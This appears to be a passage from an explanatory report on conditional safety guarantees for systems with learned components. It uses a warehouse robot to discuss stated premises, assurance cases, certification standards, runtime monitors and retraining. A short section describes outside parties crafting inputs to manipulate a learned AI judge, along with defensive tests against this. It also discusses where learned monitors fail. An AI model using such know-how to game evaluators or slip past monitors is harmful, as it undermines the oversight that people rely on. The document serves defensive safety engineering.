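Much of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Critics reserve it for claims about what will happen in the world, while the 2024 definition applies it to any sound limit on risk with respect to a model. Both sides would have little to object to if a developer wrote "provided that these eight premises hold, the robot never drives within 1 m of a person".

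Moving the problem can also help a great deal. In the original warehouse, engineers can examine eight premises instead of every route the robot might take. With a learned predicate, they have to trust another network instead of the planner, which helps only if that network is easier to test than the planner or hard for the planner to exploit. All of this depends on specifications, and *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that writing them for AI oversight hasn't yet matured into a recognisable engineering discipline.

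Defenders and critics disagree about what people will be able to model. Defenders expect AI to speed up the writing of world models as it has sped up the writing of proofs. AI has become far better at proofs since 2024, but critics had mostly accepted beforehand that it would. There is much less evidence about models and specifications, and it is mixed. The language model that learned the rules of puzzle games usually got them right, but those rules could be checked against a program, and there is no such program for a hospital or a city street.

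Critics and defenders also disagree about how much useful work lies in domains where engineers can support a guarantee's premises. One critic has asked defenders to estimate that share of the economy. The answer strongly affects whether gatekeepers could become a general condition for deploying powerful AI, which was the original programme's aim. If most demand is for systems that talk to people, advise them and act for them in unfamiliar situations, a method that works for power grids and firewalls would not reduce most of the risk.

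## How should a guarantee with learned premises be stated and maintained?

Developers already publish guarantees for systems with learned parts, and readers can judge such a guarantee only by its stated premises. The list of premises is often incomplete, and even a complete list goes out of date when somebody retrains a network or moves a rack.

### What papers write down

For their November 2025 review, Li and colleagues searched papers for phrases such as "assume", "provided that" and "holds when". They recorded each assumption, the guarantee it supported and any description of what happens if the assumption fails. They gave each assumption one or more labels by subject. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% were about modelling, for example whether simplified equations describe the machine well enough. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%.

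The few explicit assumptions about neural networks mostly described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how quickly the output can change. Papers usually treated a network like any other smooth function in the model. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, even though a missed obstacle is a safety problem.

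The review covers what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they knew. They may have omitted some assumptions because of page limits, and Li and colleagues warn that they may have classified some assumptions about networks under their broad label for abstractions.

They left out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could refute them. Whether an observation could refute it is a good test for any premise. "The camera network is reliable" fails this test and could be replaced with "the camera network never overstates the distance by more than 0.25 m", which a single tape measurement could refute.

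Li and colleagues ask researchers to state the conditions that sensors must meet, such as a minimum detection rate for safety-critical objects, and to report how the guarantee weakens as sensing gets worse. They also recommend a standard form for guarantees that involve chance:

P(P(the guarantee holds in a run) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over what happens in operation, where α is the acceptable risk. The outer probability is over the data the engineers happened to collect, and δ is the chance that unrepresentative data made the system look safer than it is.

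### A published list of assumptions

The developers of the seL4 kernel publish the premises of its proofs in ordinary language. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proofs take as correct. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as they model it, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. Users can see from this list that if they add such a device, they have to verify its driver for the proof to carry over.

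The proof that secrets don't leak assumes, as one of its premises, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers acknowledge that this premise is false because the model omits timing, so they limit the conclusion to the channels in the model.

The list of premises can also get shorter. Users once had to trust the compiler, but for some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, so that premise is no longer needed.

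*Which code is verified?*, a post on the seL4 forum, explains that every piece of C code in the kernel has a proof or an explicit assumption, or else never runs. If anything is missing, the proof fails, so the checker catches any C function that was left out. It can't catch a user expectation that the proofs don't cover, and seL4's overview of its proofs warns that users may expect more than the proven properties.

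A warehouse could publish a similar page. The premise that the network detects people correctly would take up one line, but that line would be much harder to review than 340 lines of assembly code. An expert can read the assembly code and look for mistakes, but can't tell from a network's weights which people it misses.

### From a list to an assurance case

An assurance case gives people a reason to believe a guarantee's premises, which a list of those premises alone does not. It connects a top claim to evidence through a structured argument. Engineers also call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the claim as applying to a particular application in a specified environment.

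For the robot, the top claim might be that it never drives within 1 m of a person in this warehouse. The argument is that this claim follows from the eight premises, and the proof is the evidence for that step. Each premise needs its own branch. Brake tests support the Motion premise, and recorded encounters with people support the Reading premise.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step. A defeater for Reading might be that the engineers took all the test pictures in summer, when nobody wore a thick coat. The engineers would have to answer it with winter pictures or limit the claim to summer.

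### What the standards ask for

In aviation, the main guidance on formal methods is DO-333, a supplement to the standard for aircraft software (RTCA, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, 2011). *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA report, explains that developers can now earn certification credit for formal methods without justifying them as an alternative method.

*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) described the drafting group's proposal. Developers would have to justify that their method is sound, meaning that it never asserts a property that may be false. They would also have to describe and justify every assumption. If they translated a written requirement into a formula, a review or analysis would have to show that the formula represents the requirement conservatively. Tests of the compiled program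 would remain mandatory.

These conditions suit the robot's braking rule well. They would apply equally to a formula from a language model because they don't depend on who wrote it. They would also require a justification for Reading, which a formal method can't supply.

By contrast, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project, on the grounds that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements. ISO has already marked the document for revision.

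Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for a network that detects stop signs on British roads. One requirement is that the network detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 m. This requirement comes from an analysis of how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. But if the 95% is an average over all signs, a network that missed one sign in 20 completely and detected the rest in every frame would meet the requirement. The engineers therefore need evidence about how the misses are spread across signs.

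A second requirement covers places without a stop sign, where the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the network must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. But the sentence can also be read as allowing false alarms in up to 99% of them. A language model asked to formalise the requirement could encode either reading.

The example includes enough detail about its evidence for a reviewer to find the engineers' choices and disagree with them. The training images came from German roads and a different camera, so the engineers removed signs that Britain doesn't use and argued that the two cameras were comparable. People who had no part in development assembled the verification images. Tests and formal analysis showed that the network kept its required accuracy up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used.

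UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe particular technology. Its scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes the effects of incomplete or biased training data and of inaccurate simulation models. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) describes indicators that developers track after deployment, including some that show whether the safety case's assumptions are true. For Walking, the warehouse could count how often someone near the robot exceeds 1.5 m/s.

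### Who answers for each premise

The theorems in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* separate compliance with a contract from safety in the world. Ciliberto and colleagues prove compliance from four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only true statements.
- The models of the agent's tools cover everything those tools can do.
- The contract starts in a compliant state, and the automatic control steps keep it compliant.
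- The enforcement software runs as specified.

These assumptions guarantee that the records comply with the contract at every moment. Safety in the world also requires fidelity (the records describe the world) and adequacy (compliant records are enough for safety).

How hard it is to support fidelity depends on what a record means. "The hotel confirmed the booking" remains true if the hotel later cancels, but "the room is still reserved" doesn't. In the warehouse, "the camera network reported 4 m at 10:02" requires only a log that correctly records the network's output, while "nobody was within 3.75 m at 10:02" also requires Reading.

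Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties to a contract can deal with an assumption by proving it from more basic ones, making somebody responsible for it, reducing the risk with tests or monitoring, or openly accepting the risk. Before signing, the parties record who answers for each remaining premise, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. A hotel might answer for keeping a reservation, and the operator of the enforcement software for preventing the agent from bypassing the software. If a payment company later changes its access rules, the parties can trace which contracts depended on the old ones.

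Ciliberto and colleagues haven't tested these arrangements in practice. They also stress that accepting responsibility doesn't replace evidence. For example, a camera supplier's promise to compensate anyone the robot injures won't make the network better at detecting people.

A learned judge needs particular care because those it rates could try to manipulate it. For example, a hotel in the holiday contract could write its description to win a high rating from the AI model. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the model on misleading descriptions and limiting repeated requests for a better score.

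### Monitoring premises while the robot drives

A runtime monitor checks a premise during operation and triggers a fallback, such as braking, if the premise fails. In Hawkins's example, the software that prepares camera images can reject any that are too dark or noisy, and a rejected image can put the vehicle into a safe state.

Timing is easy to monitor. A timer on the robot can trigger the brakes as soon as a picture is late, and the robot's 3 m threshold already allows for that delay. The proof then no longer needs to assume that the wireless link never stalls. The timer must check when each picture was taken, because otherwise it would miss the fault if the link delivered every picture five seconds late.

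The robot can monitor Motion by measuring its braking at every stop. If oil on the floor halves the braking rate, the same calculation raises the threshold from 3 m to 4 m, and the robot can use the new threshold from then on. The monitor won't help with the first stop on oil, because the robot discovers the problem only when it brakes.

The assumption that people walk is harder to monitor. A person running at 4 m/s would require a threshold of 5 m, so the robot has to detect the running while the person is still at least that far away. If someone walks to within 3.5 m and then starts to run, the robot can't detect it in time. No sensor can monitor whether the formula means what was intended, although investigating near misses might reveal that it measures distance from the wrong part of the robot.

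A monitor for Reading may itself be a network, such as one that flags unfamiliar pictures. The guarantee then needs only the weaker premise that, in every encounter, either the camera network is right or the monitor raises the alarm in time. Even an imperfect monitor can help. If the camera network fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, an undetected failure occurs in 1 encounter in 10,000.

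But the engineers have to measure that 90% on real failures of the camera network, and collecting 100 failures would take about 100,000 encounters. False alarms also matter, because at ten pictures a second, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of pictures would raise 360 false alarms an hour.

A learned monitor can also fail just when it is needed. If the engineers calibrated it by conformal prediction, a change in the warehouse could void the monitor's guarantee and make the camera network less reliable at the same time.

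Engineers can avoid part of this problem with a simpler monitor. A laser scanner could stop the robot whenever it detected an object nearby that the camera network hadn't reported. The robot would also stop for stray pallets, but the monitor wouldn't need to recognise people.

### Three versions of the robot's claim

A company might advertise the robot like this:

> Our robot is mathematically proven to be safe around people.

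This is an overstated slogan. It leaves out every premise, and "safe" could include protection from falling boxes, which nobody has proved anything about. A correct conditional guarantee is longer:

> Suppose the camera network never overestimates the distance to the nearest person by more than 0.25 m, and nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s. Suppose also that pictures arrive every 0.1 s, and that the brakes engage within 0.2 s of a picture that triggers them. Finally, suppose the robot starts from rest, never exceeds 1 m/s, and slows by at least 2 m/s every second when braking. If the robot follows the verified rule, the nearest person is at least 1 m away whenever the robot is moving.

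This statement would be true even if the camera network were useless. A buyer can learn from it what to ask about, but not how often the robot will come too close to someone.

An end-to-end claim has to include that information. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineers test the camera network in 6,000 independent encounters without a failure, and that a shift has at most 20 encounters. At 95% confidence, Reading then fails in at most 1% of shifts. Suppose also that nobody near the robot exceeded 1.5 m/s in 300 independent shifts, which gives the same limit for Walking. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, so the company could write:

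> In this warehouse, with version 7 of the camera network and the current route planner, we are at least 90% confident that the robot has at most a 2% chance per shift of driving within 1 m of a person. This assumes the other six premises hold. The claim expires on 30 June.

In the form that Li and colleagues recommend, α is 2% and δ is 10%. The claim would come with a table such as this:

| Premise | Evidence | Response to a failure | Owner |
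|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6,000 encounters with measured distances | Brake if the laser scanner disagrees | Perception team |
| Walking | Recordings of 300 shifts | Brake for anyone seen running | Warehouse manager |
| Timing | Measured delays on the link and brakes | Brake when a picture is late | Control team |
| Motion | Monthly speed and brake tests | Raise the threshold or stop work | Maintenance contractor |
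| Start | Tests of the switch between modes | Refuse to take over a moving robot | Control team |
| Code | Comparison with the verified program at start-up | Keep the robot parked | Software team |
| Meaning | Review of the formula, including overhanging loads | Withdraw the claim | Safety officer |
| Checker | A second, independent checker | Fix the checker and rerun the proof | Verification team |

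A 2% limit sounds less impressive than the slogan, even though the real rate may be much lower. But a buyer can see from the limit that the robot needs more testing before it works near people all day.

### When retraining voids the claim

The effect of retraining depends on what the network does. If engineers retrain a network that represents a barrier function, they have no proof until a checker accepts the new version. They don't need new field tests, because the premises about the warehouse haven't changed. If a developer retrains the language model that wrote the specification, the guarantee stays the same until somebody uses the new model to write a formula.

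Putting a retrained camera network into use voids the end-to-end claim. The conditional guarantee is still true, but the 6,000 encounters are evidence about the old network. A higher average accuracy isn't enough to restore the claim, because the new network might miss crouching people whom the old one detected. If a learned monitor checks the camera network, the engineers must also remeasure how many failures it catches, since the new network may fail in different ways.

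They can save time by running the new network on the recorded encounters, but this is a fair test only if they didn't train the network on those recordings or choose it because it did well on them. They still need some live tests, because the new network will make the robot brake at different moments, which changes what the robot meets next. If a checker could prove that the new network never reports a longer distance than the old one, the old evidence about overstated distances would also apply to the new network on the same pictures.

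Replacing the planner requires no new argument about the tools, because the theorem of Ciliberto and colleagues holds for every agent that can act only through checked calls. But the test results for a learned predicate may no longer apply, since a new planner may choose routes that expose more of the network's errors. The robot's claim therefore names the planner as well as the camera network.

The claim can also fail without any retraining, for example because the staff get new uniforms or a lens gets dirty. ISO's document has sections on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and on re-training, re-validating and re-approving AI systems. For the warehouse, the expiry date forces such a review even if no monitor has raised an alarm.
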